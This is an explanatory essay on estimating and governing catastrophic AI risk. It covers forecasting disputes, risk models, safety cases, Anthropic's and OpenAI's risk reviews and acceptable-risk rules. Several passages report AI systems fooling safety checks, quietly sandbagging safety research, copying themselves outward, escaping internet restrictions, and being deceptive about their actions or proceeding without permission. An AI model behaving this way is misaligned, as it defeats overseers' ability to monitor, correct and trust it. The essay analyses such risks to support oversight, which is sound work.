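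In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract experts' arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and sort the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal claims. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from failures.

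A sceptic who expects defences to keep up with attacks would assign a lower probability to Carlsmith's fourth or fifth premise, so evidence could in principle narrow the dispute. But podcast guests are an unusual sample, and the reasons people give may differ from what convinced them. The language models also had to fill in at least one unstated premise for 76% of all the conclusions in the study.

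### The case against using the numbers in policy

In a 2024 Normal Tech article, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable for public policy. They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use the frequency of an outcome among similar past events, which are known as a reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of other drivers, but animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide little evidence about whether people will lose control of superintelligent AI.

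A forecaster could instead deduce a probability from a tested theory. Scientists can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency varies with size. There is no comparable theory for AI, because its future depends on inventions and political choices.

The remaining evidence is the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is otherwise equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that if each forecasts a different set of events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher on a standard scoring rule.

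They go too far in concluding that overestimates of rare events are undetectable. Much of that number comes from giving the two forecasters different events. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if all were about events with a true chance below 1%. Such a test would be demanding but conceivable. It still wouldn't show that skill at forecasting rare floods or bank failures carries over to AI.

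Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules reward high estimates of rare events. A common rule gives an infinite penalty for saying 0% if the event then happens, so forecasters have a reason to stay at the upper end of their range. A forecaster torn equally between 1% and one in a million would do best to report about 0.5%. That is close to the top of the range in relative terms, but it is also the average of the two estimates, so the rule doesn't force the forecaster to exaggerate.

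Their political argument is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that "an expert feels that it is 10%" is a poor reason to ban the open release of a model. The argument doesn't depend on whether the numbers are too high. They accept that companies may use such forecasts privately. When they republished the article in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that current estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They also stressed their support for quantitative forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects.

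A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal is also sceptical of p(doom), but mainly objects to the focus on extinction. Its two authors, who have long criticised apocalyptic claims about the environment, want analysts to examine each step towards a disaster. They discuss a RAND study that rejected nuclear war as a route to extinction because there aren't enough warheads, even though hundreds of millions of people might die. The study did find extinction plausible if AI secretly produced powerful greenhouse gases. They ask why an AI able to take over so much industry in secret couldn't build more warheads.

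This is a good reason to ask forecasters about large disasters as well as extinction. It is a weaker objection to Carlsmith, who set out the steps of his argument so that others could challenge them. The essay also says that high-profile incidents involved models being tested, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. These points are more relevant to the products of 2026 than to the systems that long-range forecasts cover.

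### Whether science could test the claim

The evidence that sceptics want may be impossible to obtain. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) discusses the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a powerful enough system pursued it to the extreme. The paper takes no position on whether this is true. Testing the hypothesis directly would be reckless unless we already knew it was false, and even indirect tests may require building powerful AI.

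Kovarik and colleagues argue that a simplified model of extinction risk from AI would need several features at once to be informative. It can't simply label an action as harmful, because part of the question is whether people can specify what they care about. Some outcomes must represent extinction, and the AI system must be able to take apart almost anything in its surroundings. The system must also have a way round its restrictions, such as manipulating other agents or copying itself. Each feature makes the model more complicated, and researchers can prove results only about models simple enough to solve. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk could be real yet undetectable with current scientific methods.

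If nobody can test the hypothesis that a future AI system would take power from everyone, the lack of a scientific demonstration is only weak evidence against it. That lack isn't evidence for the hypothesis either, and the hypothesis shouldn't gain credibility just because nobody has refuted it. Parts of the wider argument can still be tested. Experiments can show whether present systems resist shutdown or hide their abilities, though not whether a future system would succeed in taking power.

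### Choosing without good numbers

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that people often have to rely on imprecise and disputed probabilities, because some choices can't wait and "doing nothing" is one of the options. A government that permits the release of a model because the risk estimates are unreliable still exposes people to whatever risk the model poses.

In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the 2024 article, Aryeh Englander argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. He doesn't conclude that governments should restrict AI, and he agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates. His argument weakens the idea that uncertainty favours leaving AI alone, but it doesn't answer the demand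 that governments justify their restrictions.

Forecasts stated in words still involve guesswork. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. One reader may take "meaningful" to mean 1% and another 30%. Carlsmith gives percentages partly because "significant risk" makes it harder for people to find out whether they disagree.

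Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a survey by the website Cybernews in which 30.4% of researchers thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. Two people who both chose "somewhat plausible" may disagree about the probability by a factor of ten. However, nobody mistakes words for measurements, and an assessor can keep that advantage when giving a number by explaining the reasoning behind it and calling it a judgement.

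### Severe stakes and tiny probabilities

Price mainly argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that seals in the booster rockets could fail in cold weather, but managers overruled them. Extinction would be far worse, so Price thinks anyone who dismisses the risk needs very strong evidence. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude limit on acceptable risk.

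Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that almost any cost looks tolerable once extinction enters the calculation. The earlier error-cost formula shows why. Suppose we value 8 billion lives at $1 million each, for a total of $8,000 trillion, and a worldwide halt to AI development would cost $10 trillion. If the halt removed the whole risk, it would be worthwhile at any extinction probability above about 0.125%. Even the superforecasters' median is higher than that. If counting future generations made the loss a million times larger, a probability of about one in 800 million would be enough.

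Nobody can tell a real danger of one in 800 million from an invented one. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imagined mugger who demands money by promising or threatening something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Price accepts this as a reasonable objection to his principle in general. He replies that it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts claim are far from tiny, and he would rely on those experts to separate serious warnings from fanciful ones.

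That reply depends on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. A mugger could also claim a probability of 10%, so the number matters only if there are good reasons for it. A sceptic can examine Carlsmith's premises and the break-ins of 2026, whereas the mugger offers nothing to examine. Those premises and break-ins make it reasonable to treat the risk as more than a bare possibility, though they don't establish that its probability is 10%, or even 1%.

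Small probabilities can also count against a halt. If a halt had a 0.3% chance of leaving humanity without a technology that would have prevented an equally bad disaster, its net benefit would fall from 0.38% to 0.08% of the loss from such a disaster, which would no longer cover the $10 trillion. An assessment that includes remote dangers of building AI but ignores remote dangers of not building it is biased towards a halt.

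Price's principle is most convincing as a rule about what to investigate. The Manhattan Project scientists Rudner wondered about ran their test after calculating that the explosion couldn't ignite the atmosphere. Homeland Security News Wire presents this as an example of demanding evidence, but it also fits Price's view, since the scientists took a remote possibility seriously enough to study it. With the same invented values, a $10 million investigation with a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a way to prevent extinction would be worthwhile if the risk of extinction were above about one in 800,000. A worldwide halt would cost a million times as much, so it needs much stronger grounds.

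### Ranges instead of single numbers

Assessors can express their opinion as a range of probabilities, such as 0.1% to 10%, instead of giving a precise percentage or no estimate at all. When they use these imprecise probabilities, they treat every value in the range as compatible with the evidence. This differs from giving the middle value with a margin of error, because they don't claim that any value in the range is more likely than another.

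A range can be enough for some decisions. A risk modeller commenting on the newsletter of Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argues that p(doom) matters only in relation to specific decisions. Suppose the costs and benefits of each policy make a duty to report serious incidents worthwhile above a risk of 0.05%, a licensing system above 2%, and a halt above 20%. With a range of 0.1% to 10%, everyone can support the reporting duty and reject the halt. The range doesn't settle whether licensing is worthwhile, and giving only the midpoint would hide that.

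New evidence may not narrow the range of estimates. If a test result is five times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, the lower end rises from 0.1% to about 0.5% and the upper end from 10% to about 36%, so the gap between them grows from about 10 percentage points to 35. Even good research may therefore not bring the agreement an official might expect from it.

The ends of the range also depend on judgement. An assessor could avoid choosing them by allowing everything from 0% to 100%, but no test result would narrow that range, because evidence can't change a probability that starts at 0% or 100%. Anyone who publishes a range therefore has to explain why values outside it aren't credible, and the explanation will rely on the same incomplete evidence as a single estimate.

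## Arguments that combine the evidence

An official assessing an AI model may have its test scores, an uplift trial, a few incident reports and a range of expert estimates. These have no common unit, so assessors can't simply add them up. They combine the evidence in two main ways. In a quantitative risk model, they estimate how often each step towards a harm happens and calculate the expected damage. In a safety case, they argue from the evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

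### Quantitative risk models

Suppose criminals make 20 serious attacks a year on a country's hospitals, 1% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $500 million of damage. A new AI model would raise the success rate to 2%. The added expected harm is

20 × (0.02 − 0.01) × $500 million = $100 million a year.

The numbers are invented, but each could come from a different kind of evidence. The number of attacks might come from police records, the change in the success rate from an uplift trial, and the damage from insurance claims. Test scores do not appear in the formula. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* criticises most public estimates of AI risk for stopping at such scores, which are inputs to a risk model and not its output. If an AI model's score on a hacking test rises from 40% to 80%, someone still has to estimate how that changes the criminals' 1% success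 rate.

The estimate of added harm is usually a range. If the success rate could rise by anything from 0.2 to 3 percentage points, the added harm is between $20 million and $300 million a year. A safeguard that removed all of that harm for $10 million a year would be worth its cost anywhere in that range. A safeguard that cost $100 million a year might not be, so it might be worth paying for another trial to narrow the range.

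The other inputs are uncertain too. With 10 to 40 attacks a year and damage of $250 million to $1 billion each, the result ranges from $5 million to $1.2 billion. All three inputs are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest at once, so analysts often run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each input at random, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to show how often each result occurs.

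The simulation will give misleading results if it treats related inputs as independent, and *The Role of Risk Modeling* finds that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such relationships. For example, criminals who see attacks succeeding will probably attempt more of them. Suppose there are equal chances of 10 or 40 attacks a year, and equal chances that the success rate rises by 0.2 or 3 percentage points. If the two are unrelated, the average added harm is $200 million. If the larger number of attacks always goes with the larger rise, the average is $305 million, even though the range of each input is the same.

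Before assigning any numbers, analysts need a scenario that connects the hazard to the harm. Safety engineers have standard tools for this. To build a fault tree, they start from the harm and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. To build an event tree, they start from a first event, such as a stolen password, and trace each way things could go from there. Adding a probability to every branch turns these diagrams into a probabilistic risk assessment.

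The method is harder to apply to AI than to a reactor. Engineers know what each valve is for and can often look up how frequently valves of that type fail. Developers produce an AI model by fitting billions of numbers to data, and nobody has a diagram showing how the parts work together. The five industries surveyed in *The Role of Risk Modeling*, which include nuclear power and aviation, also combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. AI developers can't yet give such guarantees.

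A risk model also covers only the scenarios its builders thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find more. One group writes detailed accounts of catastrophes, including kinds that have never happened, and insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The two groups would work independently, which seems sensible because writers who had to price their own scenarios might leave out the ones they couldn't price.

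The detail in these accounts gives underwriters specific causes to check, but it also makes a story easy to imagine, which can make the story seem likelier than it is. A story with five steps, each with an even chance of following from the last, has only about a 3% chance of happening as told. The method can add harms to the list but can't be used to estimate how many are still missing.

### How a safety case works

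The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems now use them too. A safety case states a main claim, divides it into sub-claims, and supports each with evidence. Suppose a company claims that offering its model to ordinary customers won't lead to a successful attack on a hospital this year. Its case might look like this, again with invented results.

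| Sub-claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The filters stop nearly everyone who wants help with an attack | Testers tried 500 jailbreaks and 5 worked | Criminals can share the 5 that work |
| Anyone who gets past the filters gains little | Students in an uplift trial did no better with the model | Experienced criminals might gain more |
| The company would catch the remaining attackers in time | Staff caught 18 of 20 staged attempts | The staff knew that an exercise was under way |

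Safety engineers call reasons for doubt like those in the last column "defeaters". A careful author looks for defeaters and either answers them or weakens the claim. For example, the company could repeat the staged attempts without warning its staff, or limit the second sub-claim to novices.

The evidence also needs an argument that connects it to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique by three safety researchers at York, objects to a published example that uses evidence alone to support the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. In the invented case, "5 of 500 worked" supports the first sub-claim only if criminals try much the same things as the testers did. Once the company writes that assumption down, a critic can challenge it.

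The effect of one false sub-claim depends on how the sub-claims fit together. The three in the table describe successive barriers, so the main claim could still be true if one of them were false. In other arguments, such as Carlsmith's chain of premises, every sub-claim has to be true, so small doubts about each one add up.

A safety case doesn't by itself estimate how likely or how severe a harm is, so *The Role of Risk Modeling* argues that risk models should supply evidence for safety cases, not be replaced by them. For example, whether the "little" in the second sub-claim is little enough depends on how many criminals get past the filters and how much damage each could do.

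### Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026

Anthropic's second Risk Report, a 186-page document published in August 2026, considers only catastrophic risks. Its chapter on misalignment (when a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend) is partly a risk model and partly a safety case. Anthropic lists eight ways a model could contribute to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, copying itself to computers outside the company, or distorting decisions in a major government.

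Anthropic then divides misalignment into types. For each type it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it could do, and how likely the company is to prevent that harm. It states most of these judgements in words, as a series of numbered claims.

| Type of misalignment | Likelihood and harm | Would Anthropic prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Present, but the expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
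| Unknown, severe, and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, and present only in some situations | The expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Anthropic also addresses what this scheme leaves out, arguing that the eight pathways cover the danger well enough (Claim 7) and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low (Claim 8). It rates the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in earlier assessments.

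Much of the argument depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. By this Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine the methods it uses to check on them. If the models lack this ability, the company can treat finding no sign of severe misalignment as good evidence that there is none. Otherwise, a dangerous model might look the same as a safe one.

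Suppose Anthropic had three kinds of check, each of which would miss a severely misaligned model 20% of the time. If the checks failed independently, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. Now add a 10% chance that such a model can fool every check. The chance that all three miss it rises to

0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10.7%.

A fourth check of the same kind would lower this only to about 10.1%. The company would learn more from studying whether models can fool its checks at all.

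A model's ability to hide things is hard to study, because a model that was good at it might also hide how good it was. Anthropic's case for Claim 3 draws partly on experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned. These models' bad behaviour was not subtle, so the company expects it would notice similar behaviour in other models. But misalignment that arises by accident might look quite different from the kind researchers produce on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made it less confident in this argument.

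The argument for Claim 5 has four steps, each of which assumes the ones before it. For harms that the company could still reverse, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that some would probably happen where the company was watching, that the company would probably notice at least one, and that it would then probably prevent the harm. If each step has a 95% chance, there is an 81% chance that all four hold. At 80% each, the chance is only 41%, so four likely steps don't guarantee a likely conclusion.

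The more attempts a model makes, the more likely Anthropic is to notice at least one. If it had a one-in-five chance of noticing each attempt, independent of the others, it would notice at least one of 15 about 96% of the time. But a model that copied itself to an outside computer might need to succeed only once, so Anthropic gives a separate argument for harms that it couldn't reverse.

Some of the limitations Anthropic states affect the argument more than others. Anthropic admits that it is hard to tell when a model is quietly putting less effort into safety research than it could. It had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's test with live internet access, in which an agent running on Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the unsanctioned behaviour. Mythos 5 was one of the two models the misalignment chapter covered, so the argument lacked highly relevant evidence.

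Claim 6 limits the danger less than its place in the table might suggest. Anthropic isn't confident that it could prevent harm from a model that was misaligned in most situations, and relies mainly on such a model being very unlikely to exist. If Claim 3 is wrong, the rest of the argument gives little assurance of safety. Claim 7 rests largely on the company having thought carefully about other pathways and found none that changed its view.

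A rating can also stay the same while the evidence behind it gets weaker. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI research as "low", but with less conviction because its best tests had become too easy. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier ones.

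The August report also corrected an earlier assessment. As ai.rud.is notes, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, and then judged its past risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be higher than it had thought. The Next Web's headline gives the scale of the gap: *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Finding this error required checking whether the filters were running, because better reasoning from the old premises would not have exposed it.

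### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

Anthropic's verdict depends on words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and even official definitions of such words conflict. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "unlikely" for any probability up to 33% and "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%. US intelligence analysts use "unlikely" for 20% to 45% and "very unlikely" for 5% to 20%.

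The differences grow when an argument combines several such words. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and an assessor calls each one unlikely, given that the earlier ones have happened. If "unlikely" means 10%, which fits the IPCC's definition, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%. If it means 40%, which fits the American one, the chance is 6.4%. Two readers could agree with every sentence of the argument and arrive at risks that differ by a factor of 64.

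Publishing definitions of probability words only partly helps readers interpret them as intended. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the words expressed. The answers tended to be closer to 50% than the panel's definitions allowed, even when participants could consult those definitions. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought answers closer to the intended meaning.

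Comparative words are another problem. In its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR quotes the claim that models trained by the company's current methods are "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own. Anyone using this claim in a calculation needs to know what the likelihood is being compared to.

Anthropic's overall ratings show the direction of change but not its size. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk that misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk after Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and in August it raised the rating to "low". The risk might have doubled over those ten months or risen a hundredfold.

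A writer who says "unlikely (we mean between 5% and 20%)" claims little more precision than one who says "unlikely", and readers can check what follows from the range. If Claim 3 and Claim 6 included such ranges, readers could check whether "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" combine into a low risk.

### Criticism from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* accepts that safety cases could help with frontier AI but argues that AI researchers have adopted the name without much of the method. Its main complaint is that researchers have mostly designed safety cases for release, when a developer argues that a finished model is safe because tests haven't found anything too dangerous. Engineers in other industries start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the product goes out of use.

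The paper compares this with aircraft. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, not merely because the test planes didn't crash. For an AI model, these decisions include whether to remove material about weapons from its training data, and whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. By release, changing such decisions may mean training a new model.

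The comparison with aircraft is persuasive about when to begin, but less persuasive about how much reassurance good design can provide. Aircraft engineers can often predict the effect of a stronger wing, whereas AI developers can remove texts about weapons from the training data and still find that the model has inferred the missing facts from other sources. Records of careful decisions are therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an aircraft, and AI developers have to rely more on tests of the finished product.

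The three York researchers also warn about "paper safety", engineers' term for a safety case that merely confirms a decision already made. Confirmation bias makes this easy to do without dishonesty. Authors who expect a model to be safe look for evidence that it is, read unclear results in its favour, and stop when the document looks complete. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has criticised safety cases for their bad "epistemic effects" and thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. The York researchers reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development.

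One possible remedy is to have a second team write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* is sceptical, noting that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. That history doesn't rule out using both kinds of case for AI. Searching for defeaters within a safety case serves a similar purpose, though it may work better when done by people who didn't write the case.

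### OpenAI's safety reviews

In late September 2026, after an agent got past the internet restrictions on a training run, OpenAI published a proposal for making a safety case before training a new model. This is in line with the York researchers' recommendation to make safety arguments earlier. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

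OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees, and use by outside customers. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. In the research stage, when OpenAI is less certain how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. The main claim stays roughly the same, but different sub-claims support it at each stage.

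The York researchers object to a separate safety case for each stage of development because decisions in one stage affect the risks in another. Suppose one team accepts a training method because monitoring will catch its side effects, and another team later reduces the monitoring because the model seems well behaved. Each decision looks reasonable in its own review, but together they leave the side effects without adequate monitoring.

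OpenAI's reviews can stop a model from advancing, while Anthropic's Risk Reports don't automatically block anything, whatever rating they contain. One argument for Anthropic's arrangement is that authors can be more candid if an alarming conclusion won't halt a product, but such a conclusion may then have no consequences. Under OpenAI's arrangement, a bad result has consequences, which gives everyone who wants the release a reason to hope for a favourable review.

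OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that it will act on bad results. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was more deceptive about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. It may be harder for a review to stop a model that customers would like.

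On 30 November OpenAI called for a similar rule for the whole industry. According to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, it proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies don't lose out commercially. Developers would first have to show that people can monitor the system's behaviour well enough. Much of the later evidence would depend on that, as with Anthropic's Claim 1.

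### When developers assess themselves

Developers usually choose the claims, collect the evidence, write the argument and decide how to act on it. They also earn money if its conclusion is favourable. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership can reject its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees these decisions.

Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and a developer can write a convincing safety case for 95% of the safe models and 80% of the dangerous ones. A convincing case then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 8.6%. If an outside reviewer rejects three-quarters of the convincing cases for dangerous models and none of those for safe ones, passing the review lowers the chance further, to 2.3%, so most of the reassurance comes from the reviewer's ability to reject cases.

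Anthropic has given outsiders some of this role. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request external reviews of Risk Reports, and the trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of the February report, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The conclusion could still have been true, but the report's argument no longer gave readers good reason to accept it.

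Internal disagreement can also be informative when a company publishes it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic published criticisms that its model Claude wrote of the August report. Claude wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly. It also disclosed that senior people had argued both for and against raising the risk level. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail.

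Claude is hardly an independent reviewer, since Anthropic trained it and chose to publish what it wrote. Its criticisms are still useful because readers can compare them with the report. The higher risk rating is more credible than an unchanged one would have been, because Anthropic had little commercial reason to announce it, though it may still be too low.

Publishing the reasoning lets outsiders find errors the company missed, or learn about errors it would rather not mention. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi writes that he had doubted the value of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld. His favourable view assumes that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst facts.

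Readers of the public version can't test that assumption. Anthropic removes text that might help people misuse its models or reveal commercial secrets, and shows the removed text to an internal team that challenges the assessment. In August it removed an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account of the incident, which would have let outside readers judge whether it fitted a "low" rating.

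## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

Anthropic's "low" rating describes the size of a risk. Even a reader who trusts the rating can't tell from it whether the company should have released its models. That judgment also requires a rule of acceptance, which states when a risk of that size is acceptable. Companies often leave this rule unstated, which makes the decision look as if it followed from the evidence alone.

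In a hypothetical case, a developer estimates that releasing a model that finds software flaws would save 50 lives over the next year, because hospitals would repair faulty equipment sooner. The release would also create a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, an expected toll of 10 deaths. People who accept all of these figures can still disagree about the release, because they apply different rules.

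### Benefits against harms

*Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) lists nine of the many rules that philosophers and risk analysts have proposed for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The traditional rule in risk analysis accepts a risk if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. The invented public release passes because it would be expected to save 50 lives and cause 10 deaths. A stricter version also requires that no other way of reaching the same ends has a higher expected value. If giving the model only to hospitals and software companies would be expected to save 45 lives and cause one death, the public release fails the stricter test, because its net gain is 40 lives and the restricted release's is 44.

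Anyone who rejects this rule has to explain why it is better to let more people die. The usual explanation is that the rule adds up benefits and harms across different people. The 50 patients who live and the 10,000 who might die could be in different countries, and under the rule a large enough gain for the first group would justify almost any risk to the second.

The rule also becomes hard to apply when everyone could die. Häggström (*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, 2025) calculates that a model with a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people kills 8,000 people on average. He thinks this figure deserves very serious weight, but he won't condemn a release on that basis alone, because decision theorists still dispute whether multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss is valid. He compares the calculation to Pascal's Wager, the argument that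 even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

### Fixed limits

Regulators of dangerous industries often set a limit on risk in advance. These limits come in different units, so they are easy to misuse. Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States limit the probability of each kind of failure that would destroy an airliner to about one in a billion per flight-hour. They based this figure on earlier airliners, which had a serious accident about once in a million flight-hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one in 10 million flight-hours. The regulators assumed there were about 100 possible kinds of catastrophic failure and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

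The British figures below come from the Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014).

| Standard | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner design | One kind of catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| British nuclear site, upper target | Accidents that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 per year |
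| British industry, limit of tolerability | The death of one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| British industry, "broadly acceptable" | The death of one person | 1 in a million per year |

Suppose that AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction over the next 50 years, spread evenly. The risk per year is

1 − 0.99^(1/50) ≈ 0.0002,

or 2 in 10,000 for every person alive. That is twice the British limit for a member of the public and 200 times the "broadly acceptable" level. It is also 20 times the target for nuclear accidents that kill 100 people, and extinction would kill 80 million times as many.

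Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, the assumed AI risk of 2 in 10,000 is about 23 in a billion per hour. That is 23 times the aviation figure for one kind of failure, but about a quarter of the figure for all 100 kinds together. However, a passenger runs the aircraft's risk only while flying. Someone who flies for 100 hours a year has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from any of these failures, a twentieth of the assumed risk from AI.

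Individual risk also doesn't distinguish between separate deaths and extinction. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, so an average person's yearly risk is about 1.5 in 10,000, not far below the 2 in 10,000 from AI. But road deaths leave survivors who can build safer roads, while extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

A fixed limit protects people from a company willing to sacrifice them for a larger total benefit. It also lets outsiders check the company's decision against a standard the company set before it knew the result. The hypothetical release fails the nuclear target because a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people is 100 times too high. The main objection to a fixed limit is that it leaves out what people gain by exceeding it. They might reasonably accept a higher risk from a technology that cured most cancers than from one that improved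 advertising.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that everyone name their "Faust parameter", the highest probability of AI causing human extinction that they would accept. His own is 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that humanity also faces other dangers, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth that much risk.

Häggström warns against treating a 2% risk as acceptable for each release. If OpenAI may take that risk with one model, it may presumably take it with the next, and so may its competitors. The chance of surviving n such releases is 0.98^n, which falls below half at the 35th release. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each could have a risk of only about 0.06%. Someone would then have to divide that total among companies, which no single company has the authority to do.

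### As low as reasonably practicable

British regulators combine their limits with a duty to reduce risk further. Above the upper limit, they normally consider a risk unacceptable whatever its benefits. Between the upper limit and the "broadly acceptable" level, a company has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

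A rule that companies must buy a safeguard unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit demands more than an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million and would prevent five expected deaths, and officials value each life at $2 million. The benefit is $10 million, so the safeguard fails the ordinary test. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the company has to buy the safeguard, and would have to at any price up to $100 million.

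The ALARP rule suits a technology that is changing quickly, because it requires a company to make cheap safety improvements as they become available, even if the risk is already within the limit. But if nobody knows how to reduce a risk, the rule is already satisfied. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the non-profit SaferAI, found that developers' measures against loss of control were vastly underdeveloped and consisted mostly of open research questions. Without an upper limit, ALARP would therefore permit a large risk of losing control of AI.

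### The precautionary principle

Limits and cost comparisons are hard to use when nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably. The precautionary principle is meant for this situation. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its proponents show that it is safe.

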